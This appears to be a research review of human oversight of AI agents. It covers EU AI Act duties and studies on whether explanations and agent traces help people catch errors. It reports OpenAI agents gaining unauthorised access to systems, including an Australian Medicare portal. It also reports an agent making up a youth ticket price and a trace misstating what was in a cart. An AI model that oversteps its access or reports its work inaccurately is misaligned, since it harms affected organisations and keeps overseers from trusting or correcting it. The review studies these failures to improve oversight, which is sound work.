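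OpenAI maintains that a monitoring system it has since extended would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. The system examines agents' reasoning and tool calls while they work. OpenAI made this estimate after the event, and METR did not assess the company's planned remedies. If the estimate is right, much the same information that took weeks to analyse could have reached people in time. They would still have had to act on it, and the staff who saw the 27 June alert did not. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

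In an Australian case, people read the records even later. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI noticed this in August, during a review of earlier model activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributes the delay between discovery and notification to checking the facts.

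The review established that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The strength of that evidence depends on how complete the logs were, because an event that was not logged looks the same as one that never happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government has its own investigation, which will also examine why its systems did not detect the access.

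The Medicare case also shows why organisations need to keep logs for a long time. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, nothing would have been left to find in August.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these concerns into duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, hiring and credit scoring. A retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so it is only an illustration here. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it.

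| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Ensure the system can automatically record events relevant to risks and monitoring |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers information on the system's limits, on oversight measures and on how to interpret its output and logs |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer where appropriate | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system while it is in use |
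| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of certain decisions to affected people who ask |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum. Logs kept for six months would have lasted until the Medicare access was discovered, but not until an investigation that started a year later.

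*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces Article 14 in full. The article requires that people can monitor the system, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use or to reverse an output, and halt the system safely. These abilities resemble the interventions listed in the previous section. The article also requires measures in proportion to the risk, but it sets no minimum intervention window. People can even reverse an output after it has taken effect.

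The Act is most explicit about explanations for affected people. Article 86 gives them an explanation after a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. None of the six articles requires the system to explain every pending decision to an operator, although a provider could use such explanations to meet Articles 13 and 14.

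These duties do not yet apply in full. In early 2026, both Kaptein and colleagues and Zhang gave August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

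Technical standards should eventually make the duties more precise. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, explain that a provider who follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. When they wrote, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on these standards. Langer and colleagues mention two unfinished documents that bear on oversight: a European framework for trustworthy AI and ISO/IEC 42105, then at the committee draft stage. A published standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, but Janssen points out that it does not define what a log must contain to establish a particular fact.

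### Can a log satisfy Article 12 and still not support Article 14?

Janssen argues that a log can meet the legal requirement for logging and still be inadequate for human oversight. If the refund agent were a high-risk system, its log would probably satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act, since the software automatically records the policy search, the calculation and the payment. But the operator would need 21 minutes to use the full log and has only ten. On this reading, Janssen's claim is right but unsurprising, because the Act has separate articles on logging and oversight, and complying with one does not satisfy the other.

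More specifically, Janssen argues that if the log omits who had authority and when the payment became visible, the retailer cannot use it to prove to a regulator that somebody could have stopped the payment, even if its oversight was excellent. He calls this reading of the Act defensible but contestable. Regulators have not had occasion to enforce or reject it because the high-risk duties have yet to take effect.

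One objection is that Article 12 already demands more than a plain log, because the recorded events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. A log that nobody could use for either purpose might break Article 12. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must contain the period of use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. This comes much closer to what Janssen wants, because it connects a particular match to the people who verified it.

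Article 13 also partly addresses this by requiring providers to describe, where relevant, how deployers can interpret the logs. A manual could define each type of entry, explaining for example that "payment.submit" means a transfer of money to a customer, so the entries would not need their own legal labels. But a manual written in advance cannot link an entry to the circumstances of a particular case, such as who was on duty at 14:02 or which policy was in force that day.

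A provider can also demonstrate oversight without logs. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which people supervise a system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. If team leaders recalled nearly all the wrong refunds in such a study, the retailer would have good evidence of effective oversight, even if its log were basic. But results from one setting may not apply in another, and someone has to decide how often to repeat the study after the system or the staff change.

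Checklists take less work. An assessor might ask whether there is a stop button and whether the operator has been trained. Buscemi and colleagues offer seven checks for human oversight, including manual override, supervision by people who can intervene, and tamper-evident logs. They classify all seven as controls, which examine processes and safeguards, not tests of how the system performs. The tamper-evident log is the only check under the subheading "oversight mechanisms". An assessor who looked only under that subheading could approve the refund log because its hash chain is intact, without asking whether anyone could have used it before 14:12:10.

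Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies it afterwards. The sixty-first event, which records the three sentences on the team leader's screen and the team leader's response, would make that harder. An auditor could compare when the sentences were displayed with the recall deadline and check whether the team leader had authority to act. The entry would show that the team leader had the opportunity to stop the payment, but not that they had understood the explanation.

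## Do explanations help people reject a system's wrong recommendations?

A team leader who reads the three-sentence explanation at 14:04 can either let the 84-euro payment stand or recall it. Researchers have studied similar choices with simulated vehicles and with AI advice on single questions. In these experiments, the system makes one recommendation, a person accepts or rejects it, and the researchers know which answer is right. In several of them, people who could see the system's reasons accepted more of its correct recommendations but did not always reject more of its wrong ones.

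### Four possible outcomes

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Unnecessary rejection | Correct rejection |

An overall accuracy figure combines both columns, so it can be high even when results in the second are poor. Suppose the retailer's agent submits 100 refunds and 90 of them are right. A team leader who approves all 100 without reading them makes 90 right choices but catches no errors. A second team leader accepts 80 of the 90 correct refunds and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones, which makes 88 right choices. The second leader therefore has lower accuracy despite being the only one supervising the agent.

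### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the most encouraging result. Participants played an operator directing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

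Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of the vehicles it had chosen. The third also listed uncertainties, such as whether fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the rates for the second and third displays and the gain over the first. The first display's rate, in the top row, is calculated by subtraction.

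| Display | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% |

Showing the reasons improved acceptances and rejections by similar amounts. Showing the uncertainties as well had little effect on acceptances but raised correct rejections by another 14 points. At these rates, a participant who saw only the plan would accept about 1.4 of the three wrong recommendations, while one who saw everything would accept about 0.6. Response time and workload did not increase.

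The refund explanation resembles the third display because it names a check that the agent left out. However, the information on Mercado and colleagues' displays was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A team leader who reads a language model's account of its own work can't assume that the account is accurate.

Adding more information to an explanation can also cancel its benefit. Bhaskara reviews an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when it gave none. When the display also showed how old the fog report was, they accepted more wrong recommendations than with the reason alone, and the result no longer differed significantly from when no reason was given. The extra line may have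 made the situation ambiguous, since participants had to decide for themselves whether an hour-old report still mattered.

In the same experiment, participants reported the least trust in the agent and rated the display least usable in the condition where they accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, though the differences in trust were small. A retailer that chose between displays by asking team leaders which they preferred could end up with the less effective one.

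### Better discrimination without more rejections

A larger and more recent experiment did not reproduce the gain in correct rejections. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles in each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route. A system recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to decide and then learned whether they and the system had been right.

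The basic display showed how much weight the system gave each factor. The fuller display added bar graphs of how it had calculated each score. Participants could find the system's errors by comparing these graphs with the map. If the system had left out rain, rain appeared on the map but not in the graph. If it had miscalculated the effect of rain, the graph contained the wrong number. Some correct recommendations also contained a harmless error, so participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they saw a mistake.

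These are the results for the 64 students who received no information about the system's confidence:

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The fuller display made the work faster and a little easier, but participants still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. The researchers nonetheless found that participants distinguished better between right and wrong advice. They used two standard measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer:

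d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and a negative c means they tend to agree with the system.

With the fuller display, participants became better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18). Almost all of this gain came from agreeing more often with correct recommendations (H), because the rate at which they agreed with wrong ones (F) hardly changed. They also became more inclined to agree overall (c fell from −0.23 to −0.40). A paper can therefore correctly report that a display made people's use of a system more accurate, even though they caught no more of its errors.

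Other vehicle experiments have had mixed results on rejections. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that a more transparent display led to fewer correct rejections. Gegoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a more transparent display led to more correct rejections, but only in blocks of missions where the researchers had told participants that the system was less reliable. In blocks with a more reliable system, people may not have examined the display closely enough to find the system's errors.

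The remaining 67 students in the 2024 experiment could also see whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned meant a 60% or a 90% chance of being right. They rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when confidence was lower, but only 64% when it was higher. They also accepted fewer of the right recommendations when confidence was lower, and on balance the information did not help. In the refund case, an agent that found version 6 of the refund policy and no sign of a newer one might well report high confidence, which would make the team leader less likely to look further.

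McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that pilots followed a system's wrong advice about icing less often when the system displayed its confidence in that advice. The confidence level was easy to use in this experiment because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so.

### Reviews, experienced operators and time pressure

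Reviews of this research generally favour transparency. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people responded to a system's proposals and when they supervised it, although results varied with the task and the display. Tatasciore and colleagues cite that review and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as evidence that transparency can improve accuracy without making decisions slower or harder.

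Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. A meta-analysis of few studies with different tasks can miss a real effect, so her result doesn't show that transparency is useless. Average performance also combines accepting correct recommendations with rejecting wrong ones, so even a clear improvement would not establish that people catch more errors.

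Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that a fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate. But when they combined this study with their earlier vehicle experiments, they found improvements in accuracy, decision time, workload and trust.

Many participants in these experiments were novices, and a student with half an hour's practice may use a display differently from someone who does the job every day. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators with a system that helps ships avoid collisions. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. However, they had to interpret the system's information rather than catch wrong recommendations. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation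 Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports tests in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Tatasciore and colleagues count the navigation and nuclear research among the studies of experts that generally support transparency.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether to accept advice about a vehicle. With less time, they made less accurate decisions and reported a higher workload. A display with more information improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit.

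A team leader with one pending refund has minutes to review it, but one with thirty may have only seconds for each. Chen and colleagues, who developed the transparency model described earlier, suggested that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. For the refund, that might be "84 euros, final at 14:12:10". This is quick to read, but it omits the version number and the fact that a check is missing, the only clues to the mistake. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested the suggestion.

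### Explanations of AI advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the best human-AI team. People can then improve by agreeing with the AI more often. If a system is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, the person can reach 90% by accepting every recommendation.

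Bansal and colleagues used an AI system about as accurate as their participants. Across three datasets, people who received its recommendations did better than people or the system alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit. They made participants more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, so participants accepted more correct recommendations but rejected fewer wrong ones. Such explanations would hinder an operator whose main task is to catch errors.

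Vaccaro and colleagues applied the same demanding benchmark to many studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They distinguished two standards:

- **Augmentation:** the person and the AI together do better than the person alone.
- **Synergy:** they do better than the person alone and better than the AI alone.

On average, a person and an AI working together showed no synergy and did worse than the better of the two alone. People may still have gained from the AI, because a pair can fall short of synergy and still do better than the person would alone.

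The results from Tatasciore and colleagues allow a rough comparison of this kind. The system was right in 75% of missions, and the students who saw no confidence information had chosen correctly in 84% of their unaided practice missions. The overall accuracy with each display is:

Basic display: 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 72% ≈ 82%

Fuller display: 0.75 × 91% + 0.25 × 73% ≈ 87%

Students did slightly worse with the basic display than they had alone. With the fuller display, they did slightly better than either they or the system did alone, though practice could explain some of that difference, since the unaided missions came first and there were only 20 of them.

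Synergy is a sensible benchmark when a company is choosing who should make a decision, but it fits supervision less well because average accuracy counts an unnecessary recall and a final overpayment as one mistake each. For the retailer, an unnecessary recall delays a customer's refund by a few minutes, while a final overpayment loses 42 euros.

### Making people think before they accept

If people accept advice without examining it, a designer can require them to answer before they see it, instead of giving them more information. This requirement is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think analytically about a decision. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), compared such features with simpler designs that presented a recommendation and an explanation. Participants who used the forcing functions relied significantly less on wrong recommendations.

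The retailer could use this approach by hiding the agent's refund amount at first. The team leader would see an order for opened headphones that cost 84 euros and enter what the refund should be. A team leader who remembered the current policy, or looked it up, would enter 42 euros, then see the agent's 84 euros and have to account for the difference. A team leader who remembered only the old policy would enter 84 euros, see that the agent's amount matched, and become more confident in the wrong amount.

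Forcing functions also have drawbacks. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it, similar to the pattern in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment. Forcing functions most helped people with a high "need for cognition", a psychological measure of how much someone tends to seek out and enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues did not determine how much forcing is best or when to apply it. For the retailer, the extra minutes spent on every correct refund could cost more than the occasional overpayment.

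### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer an explanation for these conflicting results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They suggest that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. A simple version of the idea is that a person checks a recommendation when:

p × L > C

Here p is how likely the person thinks it is that the recommendation is wrong, L is what they would lose by accepting a wrong one, and C is the time and effort it takes to check.

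Suppose the team leader's time costs the retailer 30 euros an hour. A three-minute check in the policy archive then costs 1.50 euros. An undetected mistake costs 42 euros, so the check is worthwhile only if the team leader thinks the chance of an error is at least 3.6%. If the explanation linked directly to the current policy and the check took 20 seconds, it would cost about 17 cents and be worthwhile if the team leader thought the chance of an error was above 0.4%.

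An explanation can affect whether people check a system's recommendation in two ways. It can make errors easier to find, in which case people should check more often and reject more wrong recommendations. It can also make the system seem competent, so that people think an error is less likely. If checking is no easier, they should then check less and accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. Researchers can test which effect occurs by making checking easier in one condition and, in another, adding only fluent reasons that don't help people find errors.

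The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the first part of the account:

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| They made the task harder to do without an explanation | People used explanations, and overreliance was lower than with predictions alone |
| They made the explanation harder to understand | People used it less, and overreliance increased |
| They paid a bonus for correct answers | Overreliance decreased |

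People have more reason to use an explanation when a task is difficult, because an explanation saves little effort on a task they can easily do alone. This would explain the first result, which may seem surprising because harder tasks usually lead to more mistakes.

In further experiments, the researchers measured how much money participants would give up to avoid effort. Participants accepted less money in order to use an AI system when the task was harder, or to use one with more understandable explanations. They placed a high value on the conditions that had most reduced overreliance. These experiments measure how much people value an explanation separately from how many errors they catch. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

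The account also fits some of the vehicle experiments. Mercado and colleagues gave participants a list of uncertainties that showed where the plan might fail, which reduced how much they had to search and gave them a reason for doubt. When Gegoff and colleagues told participants that the system was less reliable, they raised p directly, and the fuller display then led to more correct rejections. Participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 study could choose how much information to see. They chose the fuller display in 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult.

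### Evidence against this account

The same study is also evidence against the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Participants did not ask for more information when the researchers attached a higher risk to a decision. Under the inequality, a larger L should have made checking more attractive. The bonus in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues did reduce overreliance, so perhaps people respond more readily to their own money than to a risk in a simulated mission. That would matter for the retailer, because an overpayment costs the company 42 euros and the team leader nothing.

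Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment is harder to reconcile with the account. The fuller display made every relevant error visible and reduced both workload and decision time. If checking had become easier, correct rejections should have increased noticeably, but they rose by only one percentage point. The account could still hold if comparing each graph with the map still took effort and participants saved time by agreeing more quickly. Their stronger tendency to agree is consistent with this explanation.

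But if researchers infer from a low number of rejections that checking must have taken a lot of effort, no experiment could prove the account wrong. They need to measure the effort separately, for example by telling one group that a recommendation contains an error and timing how long people take to find it with each display.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice whether it was right or wrong. We would expect this if the explanations made the system seem competent without making its answers easier to check, but the results don't establish that cause. People might also have examined the explanations, missed the flaw and been convinced.

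Other findings suggest that effort is only part of the explanation. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, showing the age of the fog report removed the benefit of the agent's reasons, even though the age took almost no time to read and did not affect response time. Confusion about what the information meant is a more likely cause than the effort of checking it. Cognitive forcing functions reduce overreliance even though they demand more effort, which fits the account only because they remove the easier option of accepting a recommendation without thinking. People who enjoy thinking benefit more from these functions, perhaps because they find the effort less burdensome or because they have a motive that the inequality omits.

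The vehicle experiments also used displays that researchers had designed in advance, with the same layout for every mission. A language model writes a new explanation each time, and the explanation can be equally fluent whether the decision is right or wrong. In the refund explanation, the clause about what version 6 allows is accurate and makes 84 euros look reasonable. Only the clause about the missing check makes the error easier to find.

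## Do people find an agent's errors when its steps are laid out for them?

In the experiments on single recommendations, people knew which decision to check. An agent's run can contain dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Many interfaces therefore display a trace of the run so that people can see how the agent reached its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works. People often missed errors with the usual trace. A redesigned trace helped them find errors faster, but they still missed about as many. Each study had only twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, so the results are better evidence of how people miss errors than of how often they do.

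### What people missed while an agent worked

The researchers began with Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. One side of its screen lists the task, the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions. The other shows the live browser and screenshots from earlier in the run. A user can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions that the agent could not undo.

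Participants ran three tasks at once, to imitate the way people divide their attention between agents:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Of the other five recipe lists, the researchers counted one as correct and four as acceptable. For most of the wrong lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes, although the heading of the appetiser section was visible.

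The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was making up the youth price. It did this in six attempts, after failing to find the real price. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can claim a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching then.

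Nine of the twelve participants found the trace too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed unlikely. This strategy misses errors that produce plausible results, such as an estimated ticket price that looks like any other price. Some participants had doubts but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, then decided to trust it anyway.

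Reading the agent's trace did not always help either, because the trace itself could be wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held two, and the participant believed the trace.

Some answers were also hard to call right or wrong. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different figure (the average, the highest and the weekend price). In the recipe task, one of these three participants saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes but thought that was good enough. A display can show users that the agent has made such a judgment, but it can't make the judgment for them.

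### Flowchart, citation and specification

The researchers then designed three shorter summaries of a run. The flowchart is the most process-oriented, because it focuses on how the agent worked. The specification is the most outcome-oriented, because it focuses on whether the result meets the user's needs. In the refund case, they could look like this:

| Design | What it contains | Refund example |
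|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order, joined by arrows | Find order → read policy → calculate refund → pay |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | "The refund is 84 euros because the *refund policy* allows full refunds" |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | Requirement: the amount follows the policy. Assumption: version 6 is in force |

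Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, used these designs to review finished runs. They could also open the full trace. For each answer, they chose "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm". The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, so the study did not test whether software could produce them.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
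| Correct judgements of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 7 min 7 s | 4 min 54 s | 9 min 2 s |
| Average time on right answers | 5 min 20 s | 9 min 34 s | 8 min 12 s |

Participants judged wrong answers most accurately with the specification, but they also took longest with it. The times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so a reviewer at work would probably be faster. The researchers gave no confidence intervals for these figures. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst designs differ by six judgements.

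The tasks may explain some of that difference, because each design had its own three questions, two answered wrongly and one correctly. One wrong answer in the flowchart condition was a link to the wrong files for the dog genome, while one in the specification condition was a list of gyms near a museum, which a participant could check on a map. "Insufficient information" also counted as a correct response to both wrong answers in the citation condition, but to only one in each of the other conditions. Nobody worked with the full trace alone, so the study cannot show that any of the summaries improved on it.

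### Why a sensible process misled people

Six participants accepted a wrong answer and gave the agent's sensible process as their reason. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. They may have been right about the process, but an answer is correct only if the agent chose suitable steps and carried them out properly. A summary of the process mostly helps people judge the choice of steps. In the recipe task, "open the appetiser section and collect the tuna recipes" is a good plan, but the agent could still miss recipes if it doesn't scroll down.

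A simple calculation shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a plan has 20 suitable steps, the agent completes each one correctly 98% of the time, and any failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the chance of a correct result is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

A reader who approved every such run because the plan was sound would accept a wrong result about a third of the time.

The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant wrongly accepted an answer after seeing supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others thought they had checked thoroughly but had not opened all the screenshots behind a claim.

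Still, seeing the agent's steps did help people notice missing ones. One task asked for hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant saw from the steps that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer. In the refund case, a flowchart could reveal the missing policy check in the same way, but only to a team leader who knew the check should be there.

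People also found it hard to judge a result without its context. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The extra reading may partly explain why reviews with the specification took longer and were more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that some distance from the process might make people think harder, but they did not test this.

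### Assumptions, missing information and alternatives

Six participants praised the list of assumptions, and two of them used it to find errors. A list of actions can easily omit an assumption because the agent may make one by doing nothing. On the aquarium's website, a visitor has to tick a box to claim the residents' price. The agent did not tick it, which treated the family as non-residents. On a children's museum website that displayed all its prices on one page, the agent treated the family as residents. It took the easier path in both cases, and neither run included a step for deciding where the family lived.

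Participants also wanted to know what the agent had failed to find. One ranked the specification first because it was the only design that showed this. The participant felt that the other two conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". The researchers later separated requirements that the evidence contradicted from those for which the agent had found no evidence. An operator who reads "no confirmation that version 6 is in force" has reason to check the policy archive, while one who reads "version 6 lapsed last week" has reason to recall the payment.

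A list of sources has a related weakness. One participant pointed out that citations lead the reader to the pages the agent used, although other websites might give a different answer. Another wanted to see several options side by side. For the team leader, the useful alternative is the newer policy, but the agent never opened it, so no screenshot of its work could show it.

These additions help only if the list includes the important choices. In the later study, two participants suspected that an overview that listed few or no assumptions was missing something. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark that measures whether monitors can find consequential choices that nobody has pointed out to the user and locate the evidence for them.

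### A faster check that caught no more errors

For their controlled study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that this was still unknown, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted it. When a participant clicked on a requirement or an assumption, the interface highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. It also linked to the original websites.

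Twelve new participants compared this interface with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Each judged four finished answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser freely. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the tasks across participants.

They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results and corrects for small samples. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For the time participants took when they correctly identified an error, the calculation is:

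g = 0.968 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

The negative sign means that the new interface was faster.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
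| Confidence for all judgements | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |

Participants found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no effect. Only the increase in confidence when they missed an error has an interval entirely above zero, and its lower end is barely above it. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the method treats the judgements as independent although each participant made several.

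The four-point gain in accuracy also needs a closer look. It amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The paper does not list how participants judged right and wrong answers separately, but the following counts reproduce its percentages and its average confidence scores:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
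| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Participants therefore caught the same number of errors with both interfaces, and the small gain came entirely from accepting correct answers more often. Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar result with their fuller vehicle display.

With the new interface, participants' confidence was also a worse guide to whether an answer they accepted was correct. With the ordinary trace, their confidence averaged 5.0 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.6 when they wrongly accepted one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. A company using the ordinary trace could send low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer, but with the new interface this would no longer help find the missed errors. The comparison rests on only 11 missed errors per interface, so the pattern needs to be tested in a larger study.

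The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had placed the ticks by hand according to what the agent claimed, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the refund case, "the amount follows the refund policy" would get a tick, because 84 euros does follow version 6. The study did not test this suspicion with a version of the interface without ticks.

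Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so people at work might catch fewer errors with either interface.

### Errors that software can mark

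Yan and colleagues got much better results with VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's run into a diagram. Each action is a node, arrows connect it to the actions that follow, and failed actions appear in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, half with the diagram and half with an ordinary text log. They answered 95% correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with the diagram and 99.7 with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

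Participants answered questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Anyone asked to locate an error already knows there is one, whereas the people reviewing Magentic-UI's answers first had to decide whether there was one. Multiple-choice options also narrow the search. A failed command usually leaves an error message, so software can easily colour it red. The refund run has no failed command, so event 24 would look like any other node.

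A display can also save time by leaving out irrelevant steps. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs by web agents. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system uses a language model to select the relevant web pages, then reopens them as live pages with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. It found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant.

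In a study of 14 people, participants using HANSEL took less time and reported less effort on the tasks they completed correctly. The comparison excludes tasks they got wrong, so the time saving does not show that they missed fewer errors. HANSEL also starts its selection from pages the agent visited, so a team leader would see version 6 of the policy but not the current version, unless they used the live page to search for it.

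### Supervision on manipulative websites

The studies so far concern an agent's own mistakes, but websites can also be designed to mislead visitors. Designers call misleading features, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item in the shopping cart, dark patterns. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave 22 people 16 tasks, each with a different dark pattern. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight by watching a recording, which they could pause, allow to continue, or skip if they disagreed with the agent.

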